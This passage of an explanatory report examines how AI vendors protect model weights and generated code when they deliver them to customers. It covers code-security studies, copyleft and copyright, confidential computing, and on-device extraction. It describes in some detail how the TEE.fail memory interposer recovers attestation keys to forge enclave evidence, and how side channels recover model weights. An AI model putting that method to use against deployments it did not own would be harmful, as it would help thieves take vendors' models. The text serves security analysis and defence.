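*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, examines the value of the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company one year behind in methods would need about 2.8 times as much computing (2^(12/8)) to reach the same level. The estimate describes progress across the whole field, so it can't be used to price a single leak, and the researchers do not try to.

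Researchers who compared stolen training methods with stolen weights think some methods are more valuable than any single model. Someone with the weights can run the model immediately, but the model will become outdated. A better training method can improve every later model the thief builds, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

Harnesses fall within their definition and, unusually, need few resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could use such techniques to get more out of models anyone can download. The Claude Code leak was therefore useful to people who could never have trained a model like Claude. The leaked code's value may not last, because competitors develop their own harnesses and some methods give an advantage for only weeks.

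A vendor can keep its most valuable logic on its own server and ship a simpler application. But the application then needs a connection to that server, and more of the customer's data may have to leave the customer's premises. If the customer is a bank with air-gapped systems, the vendor has to ship the logic or leave it out.

### Security defects in generated code

Customers also receive the code an AI assistant writes, even when the vendor hosts everything else. Studies have reported high rates of vulnerabilities in such code, but most chose tasks on which programmers often make mistakes.

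*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested GitHub Copilot on 89 programming tasks that each carried a known security risk. About 40 per cent of the 1,689 resulting programs contained a flaw. Veracode, which sells code-security testing, gave more than 100 models 80 tasks that each had a safe and an unsafe solution. Its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* found a flaw in 45 per cent of the results, and in more than 70 per cent of those written in Java.

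Two other studies also checked whether the code worked. For *BaxBench* (2025), Vero, Mündler and colleagues asked models to write 392 small server applications, then attacked the applications. The attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly. For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues took 200 tasks from real open-source projects. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 61 per cent of the tasks but code that was also secure for only 10.5 per cent, so about five in six of its working solutions were insecure.

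Human programmers had introduced a flaw the first time they did each of those 200 tasks, so the result does not show that people do better. Experiments that compare people with and without AI are small, and their results conflict. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) studied 47 people and found that those with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) studied 58 students and found that assistance raised the rate of serious security bugs by no more than 10 per cent.

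All of these studies used models older than those on sale in late 2026, so their rates should not be applied to current products. The studies do justify checking generated code before release, and a second model can help. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), Claude Code reviewed generated programs and found subtle weaknesses, such as input checks that covered only some cases. According to the paper, reviews by a model do not replace formal analysis or expert review.

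A flaw takes more work to repair once a vendor has shipped the code to customers. Suppose engineers need 8 hours to correct a function, and testing and installing the new version takes 3 hours at each site. If the code runs only on one central server, the repair takes 11 hours of work. If 50 customers each run it at their own site, the repair takes 8 + 50 × 3 = 158 hours, and customers who patch late remain exposed until they install the new version.

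Generated code can also spread flaws that are harder to trace than those in a shared library. If 50 banks use the same faulty library, its maintainers can name the affected versions and publish one correction. When a model instead writes a similar faulty function for each bank, the functions have different names and surrounding code, and there may be no record of which bank received which function unless a host has kept logs. Correcting the model prevents new mistakes but leaves the old functions in place.

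### When generated code contains copyleft code

A security flaw can do damage wherever the bank runs the code, but a licensing problem may have no practical effect until the bank gives someone else a copy.

The GNU General Public License (GPL) lets people run and change a program freely but attaches conditions to passing it on. Version 3 calls this "conveying", which covers any transfer that enables others to make or receive copies. A company that conveys a program containing GPL code must license the whole program under the GPL and offer its source to the recipients. Letting people use the program over a network without giving them a copy does not count as conveying. Under the Affero GPL (AGPL), anyone who modifies a program and lets people use it over a network must also offer those users the source of the modified version.

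Suppose the bank asks its assistant for a function that merges overlapping payment schedules. The assistant writes 60 lines, of which 45 match a GPL library, including an odd variable name and a misspelt comment. Copyright does not protect the method itself, but this example assumes that the matching lines are original enough to be protected. The misspelling suggests copying, although similar code can arise independently when a task has only one sensible solution. If the model was trained on the library, the bank will struggle to argue that this happened here.

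| What the bank does with the program | If the library uses GPL version 3 | If it uses AGPL version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it on its own servers with no outside users | No duty to offer source | No duty to offer source to outsiders |
| Lets customers use it through a website | No duty to offer source | Must offer those customers the program's source |
| Gives customers an app that contains it | Must offer the app's source under the GPL | Must offer the app's source under the AGPL |

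If the bank discovers the problem after release, it does not have to publish the app's source code. It can remove the function and write a new one, though the library's owner may still make a claim over the copies already shipped. Under version 3 of the license, a first-time offender gets its rights back if it corrects the violation within 30 days of the owner's notice. Correcting it is easy on a server, but with an app the bank also has to prepare a new release and stop distributing the old one.

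*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that between 0.88 and 2.01 per cent of the functions written by the leading models were strikingly similar to existing open-source code, and that most models could not reliably name that code's licence. At 1 per cent, a program with 2,000 generated functions would contain about 20 such cases. Ordinary work may produce fewer, because the study's prompts came from existing functions. Shipping a program also makes copying easier to detect, since the owner of the original code can search the shipped program for matches but cannot search one that the vendor hosts.

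### Who owns machine-written code

The vendor may have little copyright protection for its AI-generated code. Freire explains that American copyright law requires a human author, so material that a machine produced alone does not qualify. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally do not give a user enough control to count as the author. People can still own the copyright in what they write, their substantial edits, and a creative selection or arrangement of generated parts.

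A company can protect unpublished code as a trade secret, whoever or whatever wrote it, provided the code has value because others do not know it and the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Delivering the code to customers weakens this protection. US federal law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to discover a trade secret, and EU law generally allows people to take apart a product they lawfully possess. A contract can restrict reverse engineering, but it does not bind a stranger who finds the code online. Once the secret is widely known, the vendor must rely mainly on copyright, and perhaps patents.

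Claude Code shows the difficulty of claiming copyright in code written partly by AI. Freire cites reports that AI wrote about 90 per cent of it, though *SDAD* (2026) cautions that no audited measurement exists. If the figure were right, and Anthropic could claim no copyright in the generated lines, its claim would rest on the about 51,000 of 512,000 lines that were clearly human work. In practice the boundary would be less clear, because engineers direct, correct and rearrange what the model writes. Freire thinks Anthropic may well have a valid copyright, with significant limits.

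Those limits on copyright would matter most against the Python version, because a rewrite in another language may keep only the program's structure and behaviour, while an exact copy also includes any parts that people wrote. Copyright does not protect a program's behaviour, and it protects the structure only to the extent that a person created it. A vendor that expects to ship generated code should therefore keep records of what its engineers contributed and not rely on copyright to replace secrecy.

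### Whether the weights are copies too

The model itself raises the same question about copying. If its weights contain copies of the books, songs or pictures in its training data, a vendor that delivers the model also delivers those copies. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled within a week of each other and disagreed on whether a model's weights contain such copies.

In London, the photograph agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. On 4 November the High Court held that an electronic file could in principle be such a copy, but that the model was not, because its weights did not store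 or reproduce Getty's pictures. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. Simple prompts made ChatGPT produce the lyrics with few changes. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns from their training data as a whole and do not store particular texts. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the words existed only as numerical values. It also held that the German exception for text and data mining covers copying for analysis, but not a lasting copy inside the model. The judgment was not final when announced. OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

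The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. The London court had evidence that the model did not store the pictures, while the Munich court was shown lyrics that the model had reproduced. Both could be right if weights contain a copy of a work only when somebody can extract the work from them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book and *1984*, but that the models tested had not memorised most books. The method uses the exact probability that a model gives to each next word. Anyone with the weights can calculate this, so a vendor that delivers a model may also be giving the recipient evidence to use against the vendor.

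If other courts follow the Munich court, the vendor may need permission from the owner of every memorised work before it distributes the model. A customer in Germany that loads the weights onto its own server could itself be making an unlawful copy. A filter that blocks the lyrics would leave the copy in the weights, so the vendor might have to retrain the model and replace every one it has delivered. Hosting the model abroad would keep the weights out of Germany, but the vendor could still be liable for answers that reproduce the lyrics in Germany.

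If courts follow the London ruling, a vendor that lawfully trained a model abroad can deliver it to British customers without the model file itself infringing copyright. Disputes would then be about the model's output, and a customer who asks for a copyrighted picture might share responsibility for any infringement.

Neither case concerned software, but the Munich reasoning could apply to it. Under that reasoning, a model that can reproduce a GPL library almost word for word would contain a copy of the library, and a vendor that handed over the weights might be conveying that copy. Applying the licence would then be awkward, because the GPL requires the source in the form programmers prefer for making changes, and nobody has settled what that form is for model weights.

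## Confidential computing on a customer's servers

A customer that hosts a model can copy it because the server has to hold readable weights while the model runs. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The customer would still own the server and send it requests, but the processor and graphics chips would block everyone, including the customer's own administrators, from accessing the model's memory. The vendor would not see the customer's prompts.

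NVIDIA, whose graphics chips run many large models, publishes a reference architecture (a design for others to follow) for this kind of deployment. NVIDIA argues that a hosted service protects the vendor's model, open weights on the customer's machines protect the customer's data, and confidential computing protects both. Elsewhere NVIDIA says the biggest risk for model providers is theft of the weights by the owner of the infrastructure, which here is the customer, the bank.

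### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, and encryption in transit protects them on a network. Neither protects data in use, as the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Schneier calls them expensive and esoteric. They are currently far too slow for a large model, which performs billions of multiplications for every word it writes.

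The practical alternative is a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor decrypts data only inside its own package and encrypts whatever it writes to the separate memory chips. Early enclaves held one small program, but newer server processors can protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Schneier describes enclaves as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. On a server at the bank, the bank runs the chips, the chip makers secure them, and the vendor controls the model weights.

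Confidential computing must protect the graphics chips as well as the main processor, because the weights spend most of their time in the graphics chips' memory. *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), from the software company Red Hat, describes how the graphics chip reserves a region of its memory behind hardware firewalls that block the host's operating system, and how the main processor encrypts the weights before sending them to the graphics chip. Red Hat was developing an open version of this with a project called Tinfoil, but said the work was not part of a supported product.

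Outsiders have trouble judging how well confidential computing works on graphics chips. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct the design of NVIDIA's Hopper chips from scattered sources because public specifications are lacking. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of the same technology, found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the graphics chip but not the bookkeeping data of the queue that carries them. The analysis still calls the technology a major step forward. A leak of bookkeeping data does not reveal the model's weights, but the encryption covers less than a buyer or vendor might assume.

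### How a machine proves what it is

Before the vendor releases a key to the bank's server, it needs evidence that the server is a genuine enclave running the agreed program. The server supplies this evidence through attestation. Its report, r, has three parts:

- h, a digest of the software that the server has loaded (a short number that changes if anyone alters the software)
- s, the state of the hardware, including its firmware version and whether its protections are on
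- n, a random number that the verifier has just sent

The chip signs the report with a private key k, which the chip maker has certified. The verifier accepts the report if the signature is valid, h and s are on its list of approved values, and n is the random number it sent. Checking n prevents the bank from saving a good report and reusing it later.

All of this depends on k staying secret. Someone who has k can write any h and s, add the verifier's n, and sign the result.

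### One deployment from delivery to first answer

In the sequence from NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the vendor would build and sign an image containing all the virtual machine's software, and encrypt the weights. It would load the decryption key into a key service, with rules for releasing it. The bank's administrators would then configure the server, switch on the chips' protected mode and start the image.

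The verifier then sends its random number, and the main processor and the graphics chip each return evidence. If the evidence matches the approved values, the key service sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

The table lists what has to hold at each step. The consequences of failure are partly inferences from NVIDIA's description.

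| Step | What the parties must trust | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor builds the image | The vendor's honesty and the quality of its code | The program may leak prompts, or a flaw in it may expose the weights from inside |
| The encrypted weights reach the bank | The encryption and the secrecy of the key | Anyone who kept the file can read it once they get the key |
| The bank prepares the server | The bank's administrators, for availability | The model does not start |
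| The chips produce evidence | The chip makers' design and the secrecy of the signing keys | An unprotected machine can pass as a protected one |
| The verifier checks the evidence | An accurate, current list of approved values | The verifier accepts firmware with a known flaw, or turns away a sound machine |
| The key service releases the key | The people who administer the service | An administrator can give the key to anyone |
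| The model runs | The isolation of the memory, and careful logging | Weights leak through the hardware, or prompts end up in a log |

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the design protects against an administrator who reads the virtual machine's memory, an attacker who takes unencrypted weights from a disk, and ordinary debugging tools. The threat model excludes a malicious image from the vendor, flaws in the inference code, logging by the application, and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service. It also excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or power use. The design also cannot stop the customer from switching the server off.

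The exclusion of malicious images should concern the bank, because the protection that hides the weights from the bank also hides the running program from its security staff, who can no longer attach a debugger to see what it is doing. NVIDIA suggests that cautious customers may want a source-code review, an outside audit or a reproducible build, which lets someone else compile the source and confirm that it produces the same program. A simpler defence is for the bank, which controls the network around the server, to block every connection the program doesn't need, to keep it from sending prompts to the vendor.

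The key service should concern the vendor more. NVIDIA's sequence places it on the customer's premises. If the customer's employees administer it, they can change the key-release rules and take the key without attacking any hardware. By default, NVIDIA assigns different administrators to the key service and the server, which helps against one dishonest employee but not against a dishonest customer, because both administrators work for the customer.

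A vendor that distrusts the customer can run the key service itself. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses software from the security company Fortanix, which has both hosted and on-premises versions. By running the service, the vendor also regains some ability to recall the model, since it can refuse the key the next time the virtual machine starts. A model that is already running would continue until then. However, the bank then cannot restart the model after a power cut if the vendor's service is down. An air-gapped site cannot reach a remote service, so it has to keep the key service on site.

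The loss of speed seems small. In NVIDIA's own benchmarks, protected inference ran at up to 98 per cent of its unprotected speed. At that best-case speed, work that needs 50 ordinary servers would need just over 51 protected ones. At 90 per cent, it would need about 56. Models too large for one server also need protected links between many chips. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, its Vera Rubin NVL72 system provides near-normal performance with protection across a whole rack.

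### Claude and OpenAI models in AWS AI Factories

The customer can operate the server under NVIDIA's architecture, whereas AWS operates the servers in AWS AI Factories, which has offered Claude on customers' premises since December 2026. ENTER.CO reports that OpenAI's models are also available through AI Factories, depending on geography. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026), each installation serves either one customer or a group that the customer chooses, such as the agencies in a national AI programme. Sharing an installation increases the number of people who can query the model, but not the number who administer it.

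The installation stays connected to AWS's cloud. HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始、自社のデータセンター内で最先端AIを実行可能に* (2026), a Japanese news summary, describes a diagram published by Anthropic. In the diagram, inference and automated safety checks run in the customer's building, and prompts, answers and stored data stay there. AWS manages the system and updates its software through an AWS Region, which is a group of AWS data centres. When Amazon launched AI Factories a year earlier, Storyboard18's *AWS unveils on-site Nvidia clusters to lock in enterprise AI workloads* (2025) reported that they also connected to other AWS services.

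This kind of installation is not air-gapped. AWS can still patch it, and the model comes with the host's misuse checks. A bank considering the offer should ask exactly what crosses the link to AWS, and how long the model would keep working if that link failed or AWS closed it.

Amazon attributes much of the security to Nitro v7. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) describes it as a generation of network cards that take over networking work from a server's main processor. According to Amazon, Nitro v7 provides "Zero Operator Access" for Nvidia's graphics chips and for Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and Bedrock also supports it during inference. Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) explains that the two measures are meant to stop anyone, including AWS staff and the model's maker, from reaching the data.

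That is a promise to the bank about its prompts. Anthropic also needs a promise that the bank cannot reach the weights. The first promise has to hold against an AWS engineer, who has management tools but may be far from the server. The second has to hold against the bank, which lacks those tools but has physical access to the server. A design can stop the engineer completely and still do little to stop a bank employee who opens the machine.

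Amazon's earlier use of the phrase supports the same reading. Amazon (2026) was already advertising "zero operator access at the chip" in July 2026 for OpenAI models on Bedrock, which ran in Amazon's data centres. Customers of that service had no physical access to the machines, so the phrase cannot have referred to keeping customers out. Removing the operators' access still gives the weights some indirect protection. If no AWS engineer can read a server's memory, the bank gains nothing by bribing one or stealing a password.

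There is little public information about how the arrangement protects the weights from the customer. Amazon says AWS meets the security requirements that Anthropic set. UA.News' *AWS to enable Claude in customer data centers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Amazon named Nitro v7 as one reason Anthropic agreed to the scheme. These statements suggest that Anthropic considered the risk of theft and accepted the remaining risk. An outsider cannot tell from them what the requirements are or whether an independent team has tried to extract a model from such an installation.

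Anthropic's agreement is some evidence, because the company would lose the most from a theft. But it also had a commercial reason to agree. TechCrunch noted that the deal could bring in organisations that had been turning to open-weight models on their own hardware.

### TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, the academic paper *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, demonstrated an attack on enclaves by someone with physical access to the server. The researchers built an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its socket on the server's main board and lets a recorder observe the signals passing through. The device works with DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. They spent under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

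The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory, so the interposer captures only scrambled data. The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic. If p is a piece of data, a the address where the processor stores it, and K the memory encryption key, the scrambled version is

c = E(K, a, p).

This formula does not depend on time, so whenever the processor writes the same data to the same address, the same c appears on the wires. An observer who does not know K cannot work back from c to p, but can tell when p has repeated, which is enough to expose some secrets. For example, a program signing a message may look up values in a small table in an order that depends on its private key. An observer who recognises the repeated values can reconstruct the order, and from it the key.

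Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they could protect at most 512 megabytes of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel switched to deterministic encryption to raise the limit to 1 terabyte.

The researchers used the repetitions to recover k, the key an Intel processor uses to authenticate its attestation reports. They could then sign a report for any machine, including one with no protection, and the report would carry the status of a fully updated Intel processor. If the bank had done this, the vendor's key service would have accepted the report and released the model's key.

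The researchers defeated the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics chip without breaking into the chip. They presented genuine evidence from an NVIDIA chip in a different computer as their own. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that NVIDIA's scheme relies on trust in the protected virtual machine on the main processor. Once the researchers could forge the virtual machine's evidence, nothing reliable tied the graphics chip's evidence to their own computer. They ran two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, without any protection and still passed NVIDIA's checks.

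The attack also required control of the server's operating system, which the researchers modified so that the data they wanted passed through the memory module they were watching. Their equipment could observe only one of the 16 channels between processor and memory, so it would be a poor way to read a large model directly from the wires. NVIDIA's biggest data-centre chips have no socket to tap, because their memory is in the same package as the processor. The interposer threatens the weights mainly because it can expose the keys that protect them.

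One of the demonstrations closely resembles the case of a model with many customers. Secret, a blockchain network, relied on enclaves to keep its contracts confidential, and every machine that checked transactions held the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one machine and used it to get the master key, which exposed the whole network. An AI vendor with 50 customers can encrypt the file differently for each one, but the weights inside are the same, so they are only as safe as the least protected customer's copy.

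### Related attacks and possible fixes

WireTap and Battering RAM, which researchers disclosed a few weeks before TEE.fail, also use interposers, but they work only on the older DDR4 memory. WireTap, like TEE.fail, reads the memory traffic and recovers an Intel attestation key. Battering RAM instead uses an interposer that costs about $50 to redirect the processor's requests to the wrong memory locations. A vendor could have protected against those two attacks by requiring newer servers, but TEE.fail works on newer servers too.

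Software patches cannot repair the underlying weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. The researchers expect interposers to remain a workable attack for the foreseeable future. AMD's latest server processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from other software on the machine but does not hide the signals on the wires. The researchers extracted signing keys from those processors as well.

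Programs can avoid some of the danger by adding a changing counter to each block of data before encryption, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's article. Identical data then no longer looks identical once encrypted. This requires a special memory layout, and every sensitive program on the server would need the same treatment, including the chip maker's own attestation software.

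New hardware may help more. *TEE.fail* tested Intel and AMD machines, so its results do not show whether Vera Rubin NVL72, which uses NVIDIA's own main processors, would resist a similar attack.

Chuang and colleagues also report that some enclave operators have begun to check where a machine is. A key service can require evidence that the server is in a recognised cloud company's data centre, or accept only individually listed processors in places known to be secure. These checks work well for a hosted service but are no use against the bank, because the approved location is the bank's own building and the listed processor is the one the bank would tap.

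### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand attackers with physical access. Schneier responded that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

The chip makers have a reasonable case when a customer rents a server from a large cloud company. The company guards its buildings, most of its engineers work remotely, and anyone installing an interposer would have to get past both the guards and other staff. The enclave protects against anyone who can reach the machine only through software, which includes nearly everyone with a motive. Chuang and colleagues agree that server enclaves were designed for data centres whose operator provides the physical security, but they object when people use enclaves to avoid having to trust the operator.

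A vendor that puts its model on a customer's server is in that position. Its argument for safety would go as follows:

1. The enclave keeps the weights secret from anyone who does not attack the hardware physically.
2. The customer will not attack the hardware physically.
3. Therefore the weights stay secret from the customer.

The chip makers vouch only for the first premise, and only as long as nobody finds a software flaw or a side channel. Nothing in the technology supports the second. NVIDIA claims in its conclusion that the architecture protects the model from the infrastructure, the data owner and the platform operator, but its threat model excludes physical attacks, so the claim holds only if the server's owner does not physically tamper with the hardware.

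With confidential computing, the employee who leaked Miqu would have found only an encrypted file. To get the model out, they would have needed to open a server, fit an interposer, take over the operating system and know how to analyse the recordings. Few employees who leak a model out of enthusiasm would go that far, and an intruder from the internet could not carry out this attack without help on site.

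In the earlier example of 50 customers, the yearly chance of at least one leak was about 39.5 per cent. If enclaves prevented four-fifths of those leaks, each customer's chance would fall from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the chance of at least one leak would fall to about 9.5 per cent. The four-fifths figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the remaining risks are independent. The improvement would be smallest for the customers a vendor should fear most, since a competitor or a foreign intelligence service can easily afford $1,000 and a skilled engineer.

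The risk depends on who operates the server. Under NVIDIA's architecture, the bank may control both the hardware and the host's operating system, and Chuang and colleagues needed both. In an AWS installation, the bank controls at most the hardware. AWS controls the software, and the published tests did not include Nitro. A vendor that wants more than the enclave's protection therefore has good reason to prefer a machine the customer cannot administer, and should then concentrate on preventing the customer from physically tampering with it.

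### Guarding a server in the customer's building

A locked cage around the racks is the cheapest measure. It stops cleaners, visitors and curious employees, and makes it hard for anyone to claim they opened a server by accident, but it would delay the building's owner by perhaps a few minutes. A cage works better with cameras that send footage to the vendor, because an owner who wanted to steal from the vendor would have to do it on camera or explain why the footage stopped.

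Seals and other tamper evidence reveal an intrusion only when somebody checks them. If the vendor inspects each site every 30 days, it will discover a broken seal an average of 15 days after the break. The article that Schneier quotes describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, and copying even a very large model over a fast link takes only minutes more, so a thief could move the weights anywhere before the inspection. Tamper evidence may still deter a bank with a contract, a regulator and a reputation to consider, because it lets the vendor prove a theft that would otherwise stay secret.

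Tamper response is a stronger protection, in which the server erases its keys and cuts its own power when a sensor detects that someone has opened the case. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's article, thinks that protecting a whole system against physical threats would take mechanisms like those in hardware security modules, the sealed devices in which banks store cryptographic keys. These devices are small and seldom need repair, whereas a rack of AI servers gives off a lot of heat and technicians have to replace its parts regularly. Sealing a rack in the same way would therefore be expensive, and some alarms would be false.

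Fitting an interposer normally requires shutting down the server. This erases the decrypted weights, so the server needs the key again when it restarts. The vendor could also have its key service withhold the key after any unexplained shutdown until a vendor employee had inspected the server. The inspection would catch an interposer that attestation would miss, because attestation measures software and chips but not a passive device on the wires. But if 100 servers at a site each restarted unexpectedly once a month, the vendor would have to do 100 inspections a month, and the bank would have to wait for each one.

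Permanent vendor staff would shorten the wait and could watch the machines. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time people after allowing for holidays and illness. Fifty customers with one post each would need about 250 people. These guards need no access to the weights, so employing them does not increase the number of people who can copy them. However, the customer can bribe the guards and controls who enters the building. A vendor with one data centre of its own could guard it far better for the same money.

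Limits on outgoing data address a different kind of theft, in which an intruder or a faulty program gets at the decrypted weights inside the enclave. A slow outward connection can delay the removal of those weights by months. The limit has to apply where the installation meets the outside network, because the connections inside are extremely fast. Hardwareluxx gives the top speed of a Nitro v7 card as 1.6 terabits a second, enough in theory to move a terabyte of weights in five seconds. AWS can impose such a limit on machines it operates, but the bank would have to impose it on itself if it hosted the server.

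Such a limit does not apply to a thief who has an attestation key. If the bank follows NVIDIA's architecture, it already has the encrypted weights on its disks and can copy them to a second machine. It then needs only the small decryption key, which the key service will send to any machine whose forged evidence it accepts. To make this harder, the vendor or operator can keep the encrypted files on storage that the customer does not control, and the key service can refuse a second request from a processor that should already be running the model.

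A government customer may be able to override all of these measures. It can order guards to leave, keep inspectors out and compel local staff to cooperate. If the vendor keeps the key service abroad and still has a working link, it could then cut the power remotely and leave the government with encrypted files. This fails if the government installed interposers before the dispute began.

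## Models inside phones, vehicles and other devices

A vendor can protect a customer's server with cages, cameras and guards, but it can't protect a phone this way. If a bank adds a small model to its app to read photographs of identity cards, everyone who installs the app receives a copy of the model, including anyone who installs it only to extract the model.

Devices are harder to protect than servers for four reasons. The owner can work on a device for months unobserved, and buy another if the first breaks. The device's memory may hold data unencrypted, so the owner may not need an attack as elaborate as TEE.fail. Secure areas on devices are usually small. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives 16 to 64 megabytes as typical for TrustZone, the secure area built into many phone processors, while a language model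 with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 gigabytes even at 8 bits per parameter. Finally, many units are identical, so a thief who extracts the model from one phone has the model that all of them use.

The loss is often smaller too, because a model that fits in a phone is seldom the vendor's best.

### From open files to encrypted ones

In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Sun, Sun, Lu and Mislove examined 46,753 popular mobile apps and found 1,468 that used machine learning on the phone. Of those, 41 per cent did not protect their models at all, so anyone could copy the model from the app's files. Other apps encrypted or otherwise protected their models, but the researchers still extracted models from 66 per cent of the protected apps they tested, using simple methods that examine an app while it runs. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that encrypting the file leaves the weights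 readable in memory while the model runs, as it does on a server.

Researchers have since proposed many stronger defences. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025. About a quarter of the attack papers dealt with theft of the vendor's intellectual property, compared with half of the defence papers. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input so that the model misjudges it, but none of the defence papers did.

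These counts of papers don't show how often each attack happens, but they do suggest that researchers have paid more attention to model theft, which hurts the vendor, than to inputs that fool the model, which hurt the owner. A driver has little reason to care whether a rival copies the car's model, but could be injured if a sticker on a road sign fools it. Theft adds to that danger, since an input that fools a stolen copy should also fool every car with the same model.

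The cheapest devices have fewer ways to protect a model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of microcontrollers, the tiny computers in sensors and appliances, which found that disguising weights, masking data and even standard network encryption required too much computing power. Secure boot, which stops a device from starting software without a valid signature, was still practical. It makes tampering harder but does not hide the model from someone who can read the chip's memory.

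### Reading a model from a chip's signals

An attacker may be able to learn a model's weights without reading the device's memory. A chip's power use and electromagnetic field vary slightly with the numbers it processes. The attacker runs the model on known inputs and records either signal, then calculates the signal that each possible value of a weight should produce and compares these predictions with the recordings. The value that fits best over many recordings is probably correct, and the attacker moves on to the next weight.

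Three projects recovered different things:

- BarraCUDA recovered weights. The researchers measured electromagnetic signals from Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers used in robots and other machines, while they ran image-recognition networks.
- TPUXtract recovered the architecture and the settings of each layer, such as its type and size, from the electromagnetic signals of Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running models on devices. It did not recover the weights.
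- DeepSteal recovered some of the bits that make up the weights by exploiting electrical disturbance between neighbouring memory cells. The researchers then trained a substitute model to fill in the rest.

TPUXtract's result is less serious than BarraCUDA's, because a thief who knows only the architecture can build an imitation with the same architecture but still has to train it. All three projects worked on networks far smaller than a modern language model. Measuring billions of weights one after another would take much longer, so a thief trying to steal a large model would probably look first for the decryption key or for unencrypted weights in memory.

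### The whole model in a secure area

A thief can also imitate the bank's model by querying it, as with a hosted service, so a defence does its job if having the device is no more useful than that. One way to express this is

g = (c − q) / (v − q),

where v is the original model's score on some test, q is the score of an imitation made only from queries, and c is the score of a copy made with everything the device exposes. If g is 0, possession has added nothing. If g is 1, the thief has a copy as good as the original.

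The simplest way to keep g at 0 is to run the whole model inside the secure area, but this is slow on phones. On Wang and colleagues' test board, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model running only on the main processor took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. Permanently reserving 8 gigabytes of secure memory would leave too little for other apps, but reserving it only when needed and loading the model into it added 11.6 seconds.

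TZ-LLM, Wang and colleagues' system, loads and decrypts weights in the order the model uses them, so the next weights load while the processor is still using the previous ones. It also lets the secure area use the phone's AI chip. Moving the chip's normal driver into the secure area would have added about 60,000 lines of code, any of which might contain a flaw, so the researchers wrote a driver of about 1,000 lines that only starts secure jobs. Compared with an unprotected system that used the same loading method, TZ-LLM took 5.2 to 28.3 per cent longer to produce its first token and generated later tokens 1.3 to 4.9 per cent more slowly.

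TZ-LLM is meant to stop a malicious app, a peripheral that tries to read memory directly, or an owner who has broken into the phone's operating system. It does not cover physical attacks on the memory, because TrustZone does not require memory encryption. It also does not cover side channels, attacks on the cryptography, or attempts to stop the model from running.

Excluding physical attacks is more serious for these devices than for servers. TEE.fail had to infer a key from encrypted traffic, but someone who taps the memory of one of these devices might read the weights directly. Many phones stack the memory on top of the processor, which makes tapping harder, but a determined owner has plenty of time to try.

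### Hiding only some of the layers

A vendor can save secure memory by hiding only part of the model, but choosing which part is difficult. *SecureInfer* (2025) points out that language models spread meaning across many layers that depend closely on one another, so simple rules about which layers matter may not work.

*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the choice of which layers to hide on five models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. The attacker kept the exposed layers, replaced the hidden ones with layers of the same shape containing random numbers, then trained the model on 51,000 examples to behave like the original. The researchers compared the copy's scores with the original's on 16 benchmarks.

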